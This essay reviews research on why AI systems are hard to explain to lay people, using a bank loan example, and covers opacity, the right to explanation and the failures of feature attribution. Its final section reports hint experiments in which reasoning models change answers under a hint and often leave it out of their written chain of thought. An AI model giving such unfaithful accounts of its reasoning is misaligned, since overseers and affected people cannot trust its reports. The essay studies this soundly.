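# Explaining opaque AI systems and their ethical issues to non-specialists

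## What makes an AI system hard to explain, and to whom

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives typical outputs such as a rejected credit card application, a denial of bail, or a donor organ going to another patient. The person affected often cannot find out how or why the system produced its output, and with many current systems the engineers cannot fully explain it either. This is usually called opacity. It matters ethically because unfair treatment and errors are harder to notice, and harder to attribute to anyone, when nobody can follow the decision.

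Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a scoring system, gets a poor score, and turns her down. She wants to know why.

### Written rules and trained models

The bank could use an older kind of program, in which a programmer works with the loan officers to write out the rules. The program might refuse anyone who has recently defaulted or whose repayments would take too much of their pay, and accept everyone else. It may be long and tedious, but somebody wrote each line for a reason, and the bank can tell the applicant in ordinary words which rule led to her refusal. Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box?*, calls this top-down programming and contrasts it with the bottom-up method of machine learning.

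In machine learning, engineers collect records of past loans and how each one turned out, and a training procedure finds a formula that fits them, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The most capable systems use neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a "weight". The applicant's details enter as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and passes on a total, and the last layer gives the score. Whenever the network gets a past loan wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across all the records. The finished model is an arrangement of units and a very long list of numbers. Large language models, which are used in chatbots,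 are trained in a similar way on text instead of loan records, and they can have many billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

An engineer can read a system's weights, but a weight means very little alone. It has its effect only in combination with many others, and the same weight helps score quite different applicants. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured the extent of this problem in small language models. They set one weight at a time to zero, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, had another AI write a short description of those places, and then checked the description against fresh text. In two ordinary models, the description passed this check for 0.4%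 and 1.5% of the weights. In two models whose makers had forced nearly all weights to zero during training, it passed for 15% and about 10% of the remaining weights. The test is lenient because it covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Since autumn 2026 this point has needed a qualification, because language models can now read some small networks directly from their numerical weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models a network that plays the video game Breakout. Both translated it into a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. However, the network was effectively a written program already, because GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had composed its weights directly, without any training, and had left 96% of them at zero. When the same researchers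 trained networks in the normal way on three new games, Astra could identify where things were on the board but mostly not how the games worked.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on image-sorting networks of about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on individual layers but mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs of land almost perfectly for one that sorts pictures of animals. Larger networks are harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did less well at 3,457. When a model has billions of weights, a printout of them still explains nothing to anyone.

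### Three forms of opacity

Unreadable weights are only one possible reason the applicant can't get her answer. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how models compute and how people reason. She separated them because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends this point to AI governance.

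Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. The bank knows at least roughly what goes into its scores but will not tell the applicant. It usually argues that competitors would copy the system and that applicants would manipulate their applications to get loans they cannot repay. The bank can remove this opacity by disclosing how it scores applicants, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Danaher considers secrecy the easiest of the three forms to deal with because people created it and can end it, though he expects powerful interests to resist. Where full publication would do real damage, he suggests that auditors inspect the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines.

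Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of the defences of secrecy. A bank that keeps its scoring system secret may be protecting its innovation or hiding a poor or biased system, and outsiders cannot tell which. Not every change in behaviour is gaming. If an applicant learns that missed payments counted against her and starts paying on time, she has become a better borrower. The trade-secret argument is also weaker for scoring systems than for ordinary products. Rivals can usually buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long its secrets last, but a scoring system is never sold that way, and each applicant sees only the decision about her. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that some facts, above all how often the system errs for different groups of people, can be disclosed without exposing trade secrets or enabling gaming,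 and that the law should require their disclosure.

Suppose the bank gives the rejected loan applicant all its code, weights and documentation. The system is still opaque to her because she lacks the training to read them. She must either learn how or have someone explain them to her. Danaher mentions programming lessons in schools, academics who work on public understanding, and Burrell's suggestion of specialist journalists. Education is slow, and it would be odd to expect everyone who is refused a loan to learn to code, so an intermediary looks more practical. Cofone and Strandburg propose independent auditors and expert government agencies for material that is harmless to publish but useless to most readers.

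An engineer who can read the whole scoring model may still be unable to tell a rejected loan applicant why she failed in terms she would recognise as a reason. The engineer can repeat the calculation and confirm the score, but the score comes from thousands of small multiplications, and the combination that led to the rejection need not correspond to "too much debt" or anything else a loan officer would say. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of this opacity. A system is opaque in practice when it has too many weights for an otherwise competent reader to understand, and opaque in principle when no human, including its developer, is in a position to understand it.

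An experiment by Goworek and colleagues helps show where the mismatch comes from. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without training the network. Its networks got about half the digits right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. People can easily recognise a 9, but very few could write down a rule that picks out all the 9s and nothing else. Training avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need the rule, but afterwards there may be no rule to show anyone.

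Removing this form of opacity would take a model simple enough to follow, or research good enough to make complicated models legible. Disclosure laws and better schooling would not help. Danaher thinks redesign is the only solution, and a hard one because opaque systems are already in use. Cofone and Strandburg are less pessimistic, because whoever deploys a system chooses the type of model, and a more readable one often performs only slightly worse. A more readable model seems a serious option for loan scoring, and a bank that rejects it should have to say what it gained. It is not yet a serious option for language models. Even in the purpose-built models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, most of the weights still in use went unexplained.

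In the later *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), Müller distinguishes shallow opacity, which is a matter of power; standard opacity, which comes from the method of processing; and deep opacity, which concerns what the data might still reveal under new methods or alongside new data. Burrell's scheme has no counterpart to deep opacity, which bears more on privacy than on the applicant's question. Her scheme is more useful here because it helps identify who could address each form of opacity.

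### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different things, as the loan case shows, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means making information about a system, its data, its maker or its use available to others. A bank that publishes its code and weights is transparent, but the applicant may still not understand the decision. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model works inside, and the word also refers to research that tries to increase it. A short list of written rules is highly interpretable even if the bank keeps it secret. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced an output or behaves as it does, such as a letter telling the applicant that the decision was based on her recent missed payments.

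Each can occur without the other two. Explanation without interpretability is the awkward combination. Engineers can apply a separate method after the fact to a model they cannot follow and get a tidy list of reasons. The applicant cannot check whether those reasons match what the model computed.

### Who needs to know, and for what

A good explanation for the engineer would be a bad one for the applicant. Other outsiders also have decisions to make, and most of them, including most officials and journalists, are non-specialists too, meaning they have no technical training in AI.

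| Audience | In the loan case | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The loan officer who sees the score | Whether to follow it or overrule it |
| People subject to decisions | The applicant | Whether to contest the refusal, change something and reapply, or let it go |
| Officials | A financial regulator | Whether to permit the system, investigate it or order changes |
| Journalists | A reporter who hears of several similar refusals | Whether there is a pattern, and whether the bank's account of it holds up |
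| The wider public | Voters and other customers | Whether banks should decide loans this way at all |

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that different audiences can receive different information, so disclosure need not be all-or-nothing. The applicant needs information about her own case, while a regulator, who can do little with a single case, needs to see the pattern across thousands.

When the subject is an ethical issue, though, all of them need to know, in some form, who could be harmed, how likely the harm is, how sure the developer is about that likelihood, and who can put it right. For example, the bank's model might turn down recent immigrants more often than their repayment records warrant, and the applicant might be one of them.

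Secrecy about a bank's model keeps a refused applicant from learning who could be harmed. The bank could count its refusals by group, but she sees only her own and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. Something similar happened with Amazon's CV-screening model, an example Cofone and Strandburg use. Amazon found in testing that the model put women at a disadvantage, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report in 2018. Secrecy can also hide who could fix the model. If the bank bought it under a confidential contract, the applicant may not know that a supplier exists, let alone whether the bank or the supplier could correct the fault.

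Even if the bank published its error rates, an applicant without technical skill could not use them to work out how likely it is that the bank was wrong about someone like her. The rates would appear in a technical document that separates good borrowers wrongly refused from bad ones wrongly accepted, and estimates both from test data that may or may not resemble her. Specialists face a different problem, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg accept that true error rates are sometimes unavailable. In those cases, they use how the decisions divide among groups, which the bank can count without knowing who would have repaid, and without anyone understanding how the model works.

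The mismatch limits how confident the developer can be. Tests on past applicants show only how the model performed on those applicants. To predict how it will perform on people unlike them, the developer would need to know which patterns the model relies on, and Müller points out that the programmer of a trained network does not really know. An honest developer can tell the applicant that the tests went well but that the model's performance on people unlike those tested is uncertain. This is hard to tell a layperson without sounding evasive or alarming, and a bank has an obvious motive to leave out the uncertainty.

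Several kinds of evidence bear on how to explain AI systems and their ethical issues to non-specialists, and they answer different questions. Philosophical and legal arguments address what an explanation is for and who has a claim to one, but they cannot show that any listener understood. Tests on models check whether an explanation matches the model's computation, without involving a listener. Audits count what developers publish, whether or not anyone reads it. Experiments with lay people come closest to measuring understanding, though a volunteer judging an invented loan has less at stake than a real applicant. Surveys and citizens' juries record what people want to know, which may differ from what would help them. Statutes and court rulings establish what an institution owes a person it has turned down. Individual cases show what happened when somebody tried to explain a real system to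 the public, but each covers only one set of circumstances.

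## Arguments about what explanation can achieve and who is owed one

Even if a bank published everything about its scoring model, a rejected loan applicant could not understand most of it. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about what she would gain from the disclosure and whether the bank owes her anything beyond an accurate score.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticize the reasoning behind most calls for transparency, which is that observing a system gives people insight into it, the insight gives them knowledge, and the knowledge lets them hold the system's makers to account. They list ten ways this can fail, several of which apply to the applicant.

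An organisation that has to disclose its records can release so many that it hides the important ones. Disclosure also shifts work from the bank to the loan applicant. She has to find the information, interpret it, compare it with what other lenders publish and decide what to do, which takes time and statistical knowledge she may not have. Even if she discovers something wrong, the bank may carry on as before, because exposure only changes the behaviour of institutions that have something to fear from it.

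Ananny and Crawford also doubt that the code is the right thing to look at, and would rather people look across the whole system than inside one part of it. A lending system, for example, includes the loan officers, the data they collect and the circumstances in which they overrule the score, and the bank may retrain the model next month.

These arguments are convincing against the view that disclosure is enough, but much weaker against the view that it is necessary. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. Auditors and journalists could read the code on the applicant's behalf, just as they read banks' accounts for savers. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that an algorithm becomes transparent only through a critical audience that takes an interest in it. They mean this as a warning against relying on publication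 alone, but it also suggests a remedy, since expert intermediaries can be that audience.

This remedy works only if somebody pays the intermediaries, the bank lets them see enough, and they work for the public. Kemper and Kolkman note that outsiders, even small groups of experts, can review the full code of very few systems. The intermediaries also need some means of changing things. Writing about public services in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) adopt an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where somebody can understand and use it. They add that transparency means little to people who cannot act on what they learn. An auditor who can report to a regulator with power over the bank meets that standard better than a public website does.

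### Rules that are clear but make no sense

Even an auditor who can read a model may be unable to judge whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why by distinguishing two properties that people tend to confuse.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so many, so complicated and so dependent on one another that nobody can follow them. The test that Selbst and Barocas use is whether a person could work out mentally what the model would do with a given case. Four mathematical properties affect this:

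- **Linearity.** In a linear model, each extra £100 of debt lowers the score by the same amount.
- **Monotonicity.** More debt always pushes the score in the same direction, even if the size of the effect varies.
- **Continuity.** A small change in debt never makes the score jump.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of factors in the model. People can picture two or three at once, but not two hundred.

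A model with few factors that behaves well in the other three respects is easy to follow, but it may still be nonintuitive, meaning that it relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn this into a hiring rule that anyone could understand and apply. An analyst at the company involved suggested that installing a browser marks someone as an informed consumer, but the correlation may be a coincidence.

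Nobody can decide whether it is fair to hold an applicant's browser against them without knowing what the choice of browser indicates. If it indicates conscientiousness, the rule is odd but arguably defensible. If it indicates youth, or having grown up with a computer at home, the employer is selecting on age or family income without knowing it. Because the rule is the same in each case, a complete and accurate description of the model does not settle whether the rule is fair.

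According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgement about it, and sometimes this works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on pneumonia patients' records linked asthma to lower risk. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they came to hospital sooner and doctors treated them more urgently. But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer, a doctor would not have known whether to discard the link or investigate it.

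People also accept intuitive explanations too easily. Another well-known model, built to tell wolves from huskies, turned out to rely on snow in the background of the photographs, and the usual explanation is that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They had to look it up, and they concluded that an explanation for huskies in the snow would have sounded just as plausible.

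One response to strange correlations is to remove only those that look plainly wrong, but this leaves in hidden stand-ins for race or income. Some legal scholars prefer to permit only factors with an understandable link to the outcome. This is safer, but it discards real patterns that people had not thought of, and finding such patterns is much of the reason for using machine learning. Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document why the rules are as they are. A lender can aim to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people other lenders overlook, and each aim produces a different model. The lender's records should show which aim it chose, what it considered and rejected, and how its staff use the scores.

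Documentation would help an auditor a good deal, but it would not tell her what the browser stands for. The developer writes the documents, and even a careful developer may not know. The auditor can still count refusals by group, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest, without knowing what the factors mean. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Maya Krishnan's case against requiring interpretability. Krishnan holds that such counts are enough to identify bias. They do reveal a disparity, but to judge whether the bank has a good reason for it, the auditor still has to ask what the factors mean.

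### Whether accuracy is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that, in much of medicine, nobody needs to be able to explain how an AI system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both, because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that this was false.

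London argued that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get a model they can explain. He reasoned that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, that careful testing can still establish that something works, and that a less accurate diagnostic tool means missed diseases and unnecessary tests. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He did not consider accuracy sufficient, though, and wanted regulators to restrict each system to tasks it had been shown to do well in trials that measure what happens to patients. He also read the asthma case differently. In his view, the model was right about who would die under normal hospital care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care.

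Buijsman replies, however, that a drug trial tests the treatment as patients receive it, while a model's accuracy score tests the model alone. In high-stakes settings a person normally makes the final decision, so how well the person and the system do together is what matters. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was right 75% of the time. Buijsman adds that institutions improve by finding out why they went wrong, which is difficult when the system that advised them is opaque.

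London could accept most of this, since he asked for trials of real outcomes. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite the usual misuse, there is no outcome-based objection to it. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to the charge of lethal prejudice that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that the black box cannot save lives if they refuse to use it.

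London's argument is weaker outside medicine. A patient and her doctor both want her to recover, so an accurate diagnosis serves them both. A bank wants to avoid bad loans, and when it turns down someone who would have repaid, that person bears most of the harm. Lending also has no good equivalent of a drug trial, because the bank would have to lend to people it meant to refuse. "It works, and we don't know why" is a reasonable thing to tell someone about lithium, but much less reasonable to tell a loan applicant, because a system that works for the bank may not work for her.

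### What people need explanations for

The applicant might also object that she never complained about accuracy. In 2009 the schools of Washington, D.C. began evaluating teachers with a complex proprietary model, and dismissed some of them partly because of its results. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, thinks that the city wronged them, and would have done so even if the model had picked out the worst teachers.

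Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. For a right to explanation, the interest is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected. She limits the argument to institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. A private company can be such an institution if it distributes something important enough, and access to credit is a good candidate. The right also applies to opaque human bureaucracies.

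She concludes that institutions must tell people which factors lead to which decisions, and what justifies the rules. Because most people could not use this information without help, she would have experts provide the explanations for free. This partly addresses Ananny and Crawford's worry about shifting the burden.

Her three kinds of self-advocacy require different information, though. A popular format is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the output to change: "we would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". This may help the applicant plan, but it gives her little to contest because it doesn't show whether the bank's rule about income was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas complain that such explanations teach people to meet a system's criteria without questioning them, which shifts responsibility for bad results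 from the designers to the people affected.

The hardest condition to meet seems to be that explanations protect the interest better than anything else would. The bank could publish its model's aims, the data it uses and its error rates, let applicants correct their records, and have a human reconsider any refusal on request. Applicants could plan and contest decisions to a fair extent with that. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny that there is a right to explanation in most cases, or in most senses of the phrase. They accept that explanations are sometimes valuable, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Buijsman takes a middle position. He thinks that information about the whole system lets people challenge the system, but doesn't help them when a broadly acceptable system has made a mistake about them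 in particular. That seems right for the loan applicant. A human review would help her only if the reviewer could say what the mistake was, and the bank would then be giving her an explanation.

### The charge of a double standard

When a loan officer turns someone down, he gives reasons, but nobody can check them against what went on in his brain. He may not know himself whether the applicant's short employment history or accent put him off. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand a full account of a machine's inner workings are asking for something they have never asked of human decision-makers. Courts hear appeals against judges' decisions on the basis of the reasons the judges state, without examining the judges' brains. Zerilli and his colleagues concluded that an explanation of a machine's decision should likewise give the considerations behind it.

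This is a good argument against requiring anyone to account for every weight in a model. It doesn't justify giving the applicant no explanation, although people sometimes use it that way. Human officials owe people reasons for their decisions, so if the same standard applies to the bank, it owes her reasons too.

Humans and models also differ in ways that could make a higher standard for the model quite fair. When a person gives reasons, he commits himself to them as well as reporting how he thought. The officer who refuses one applicant for a short employment history has to treat the next one alike or explain the difference, and his manager can question him about it. An automatically generated letter commits nobody unless the bank agrees to stand behind it. A faulty model can also harm more people than a prejudiced officer, because it can make the same mistake about every applicant in the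 country, not just those who come to one desk.

Explanation is also technically difficult, because the model may not work in a loan officer's terms. The bank then generally has to extract reasons afterwards with a separate method, which produces what researchers call a post-hoc explanation. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) consider such explanations of very little value to legislators who want transparency. They would rather institutions chose an interpretable model where one is appropriate, and admitted that it may be less accurate. In his later *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli concentrates on explanations that purport to justify a decision. Justification is a demanding purpose, because a reason that played no part in the decision cannot show that the decision was sound.

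### Giving the opaque system a different job

Buijsman tries to satisfy both camps by moving the requirement. What people need explained, he argues, is the decision, and an institution can often explain its decision even if it used an opaque system along the way. The trouble comes when the system's output is the decision in all but name, as when a model says "refuse" and an officer clicks to confirm. He gives three examples of better arrangements:

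| Setting | What the opaque system does | Who can explain the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce uncertainty | The clinician, from the test results |
| Breast screening | Reads each scan independently of one radiologist; either can refer the woman for further tests | The doctors who carry out the follow-up |
| Health insurance | Pays the clear claims automatically and passes on the rest | The employee who examines the remaining claims without AI assistance |

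The bank could copy the insurer by having its model approve the safest applications and an officer who never saw the score decide the others. The applicant would then get a person's reasons for refusing her, and could argue with them.

This is the most useful proposal in the debate, but it hides some of the opacity instead of removing it. A woman whom only the AI flagged goes for more tests, and nobody can tell her why it flagged her. If the bank's model sends recent immigrants to the slow queue more often than other people, each of them may eventually get a well-reasoned decision, but none will learn why it took three weeks. The officer also knows that the model approved none of the files on his desk, which may affect how he judges them. The bank would also lose the model's help on the difficult cases, where it presumably wanted help most.

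*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* defends the view that people of good character and well-trained judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they know enough about what it does. In one of its examples, a system flags someone as a threat, and a security officer looks at the video and sees that the person is unarmed. The officer doesn't need an explanation because he can check the output against what he sees. A loan officer can't do this, since nobody can see whether an applicant will repay. Experience does not solve this problem either. In the recruiter study that Buijsman cites, the more experienced recruiters did better than others when the system was poor and worse when it was good, apparently because they relied on their own judgement in both cases. The applicant also can't tell whether the loan officer has the character and judgement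 that this view requires.

Much of this dispute depends on how well explanations work, which nobody can establish by reasoning alone. Buijsman thinks that good explanations would help people notice when a system is wrong. He acknowledges that the usual methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments, though a few explanations designed for a particular task did better. He argues that participants who saw the usual explanations became no better at predicting what the system would do, so they had not really understood it. That is a fair reading, but it leaves only a handful of studies supporting his claim. Vredenburgh's right to explanation faces a similar uncertainty, because it is worth the burden it imposes only if a reasonable share of recipients can use explanations to plan or contest something. Measuring that share will take experiments with real explanations and real people.

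## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation only if it is true of the model that was used to reject her. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. A letter blaming her missed payments could be clear, courteous and plausible, but still unfaithful if the model's decision depended on something else. Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without involving the people it is meant for, by comparing it with the model's behaviour or internal workings. Explanations of many current systems often fail these tests, so a developer who sincerely wants to explain a decision may have no faithful explanation to give.

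### Dividing the credit for a refusal

Many post-hoc explanations of scoring models are feature attributions, which give each input, such as income, a share of the credit for the output. A common way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular explanation tool, applies it to models.

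The calculation starts from a comparison applicant and changes her details into the real applicant's one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each step. A step can be large or small depending on what has already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share. $S$ is any group of the other features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the real applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The term in square brackets is the effect of changing feature $i$ after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

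Suppose the bank is choosing between two models that use only income and postcode. Model A refuses a loan if the applicant's income is low and her postcode is on a flagged list. Model B refuses a loan if either condition is met.

| Income | Postcode | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Not flagged | Approve | Approve |
| Low | Not flagged | Approve | Refuse |
| Normal | Flagged | Approve | Refuse |
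| Low | Flagged | Refuse | Refuse |

The applicant has a low income and a flagged postcode, so both models refuse her. The comparison applicant has neither, and both models approve her. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The two features can be taken in two orders, and each order gets a weight of 1/2.

Under model A, changing income first has no effect, because the postcode is not yet flagged, and changing it second moves the output from 0 to 1. Under model B, changing income first moves the output from 0 to 1, and changing it second has no effect, because the postcode has already caused a refusal. Income's share is the average of its effects in the two orders, which is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 under both models. The same calculation gives the postcode 1/2. The applicant is therefore told that income and postcode each contributed half, whichever model the bank uses.

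Yet the two models treat people very differently. Model B refuses anyone from a flagged postcode, however well paid, and this is the ethical question if those postcodes are where recent immigrants live. Model A can also be criticised, since it would lend to an equally poor applicant from another district, but it does not shut out a whole neighbourhood. Under model A, changing one feature reverses the outcome, so the applicant could get the loan by earning more without moving, whereas under model B she would have to earn more and move house.

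The shares are correct Shapley values, and they add up to the full difference between the two applicants. But the method reduces four outputs to two numbers, which don't distinguish "and" from "or".

The shares also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If that person has a low income and an unflagged postcode, the postcode's share of model A's decision is 100% and income's is zero. For model B, both shares are zero, because it would have refused the other person too. A bank using model A could therefore truthfully tell the applicant that her postcode accounted for half the decision, or for all of it.

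### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a similar problem affects far larger models. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, two properties that sound desirable. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get on its own whenever the model only adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

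Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a test. The user sees the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviors of the model near an applicant, for example whether slightly more income raises or lowers her chances. The test has two success rates, one for models where income helps and one for models where it hurts, each measured on the model where the user does worst. They proved that with a complete and linear method, the two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total a user would get by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin.

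The proof uses the fact that the attribution depends partly on how the model treats the comparison cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. If more income helps people like her in one model and hurts them in another, a mathematician can change how each model treats people unlike her until its attribution takes any chosen value, while leaving its treatment of people like her unchanged. The two models can then have identical attributions for this applicant, and a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart.

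This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular bank's explanations mislead. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, and it assumes inputs that vary continuously, so the yes-or-no loan example illustrates the problem but isn't covered by the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied less extreme conditions. For single-input models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, they showed that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a suitable set of comparison cases.

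They then tested real networks on eight standard datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. To measure a feature's real effect, they varied it slightly while holding the others fixed and watched the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing when used to tell whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the feature mattered at all. On data in tables, simpler methods that look only at how the model behaves close to the case could do better. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

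Readers therefore cannot conclude from a positive share for income that more income would help, or from a share of zero for postcode that the model ignores postcodes. People do read attributions this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Their alternative is to decide what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. In the loan example, a single run is enough. Given a well-paid applicant with a flagged postcode, model A approves her while model B refuses. For an auditor with a specific suspicion, this seems clearly better than an attribution. However, it requires access to the model, and somebody has to think of testing postcodes. The changed inputs may also describe a person who could not exist, such as someone who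 moves to an expensive district while her rent stays the same, and the model's output for such a person may mean little.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) tries to improve the attributions. It proves that attribution to single features fails even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. One way of crediting groups distinguishes the two loan models. Under model A, the pair "low income and flagged postcode" gets a credit of 1 and the single features get 0. Under model B, each feature gets 1 and the pair gets −1, to avoid counting the same refusal twice. An engineer could use these scores, but telling the applicant that a combination of her circumstances counted for −1 would not help her much.

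### Methods that disagree with one another

A bank that distrusts one attribution method might check it against another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen the same bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

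The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants. They checked whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and agreed on the direction of each effect. On data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had 20 features. With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same place less than a tenth of the time. On images, two of the methods agreed closely once the researchers had divided the pictures into larger patches.

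Two explanation methods can disagree even when both have calculated correctly, because they measure different things. For example, one method reports how far the output would move if one feature alone changed. It gives income and postcode 1 each under model A and 0 each under model B, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 under both models. A lay reader who receives only one of these sets of numbers is unlikely to know what it measures.

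When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or showed no idea how to choose. If the bank's experts have no principled way of choosing, the explanation an applicant gets depends on which software the experts prefer.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more, which may also make its behaviour simpler. Agreement is only limited evidence that explanations match what the model does, because two methods can share a blind spot. In the loan example, any method that gave each feature 1/2 would agree perfectly with the Shapley value without revealing whether the bank used model A or model B.

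### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written in ordinary words before the answer. If the bank had a language model assess loan files, its chain of thought might read much like a loan officer's notes, and the applicant could follow it without any training. But the model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and the considerations in it may not be the ones that determined the answer.

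Researchers test whether a model's explanation matches what it does by adding a hint to a question. They first give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again, adding that an expert favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If the chain of thought argues for C only on the merits, it has left out what probably changed the answer. The researchers report the percentage of changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint.

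*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a fairly encouraging result. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

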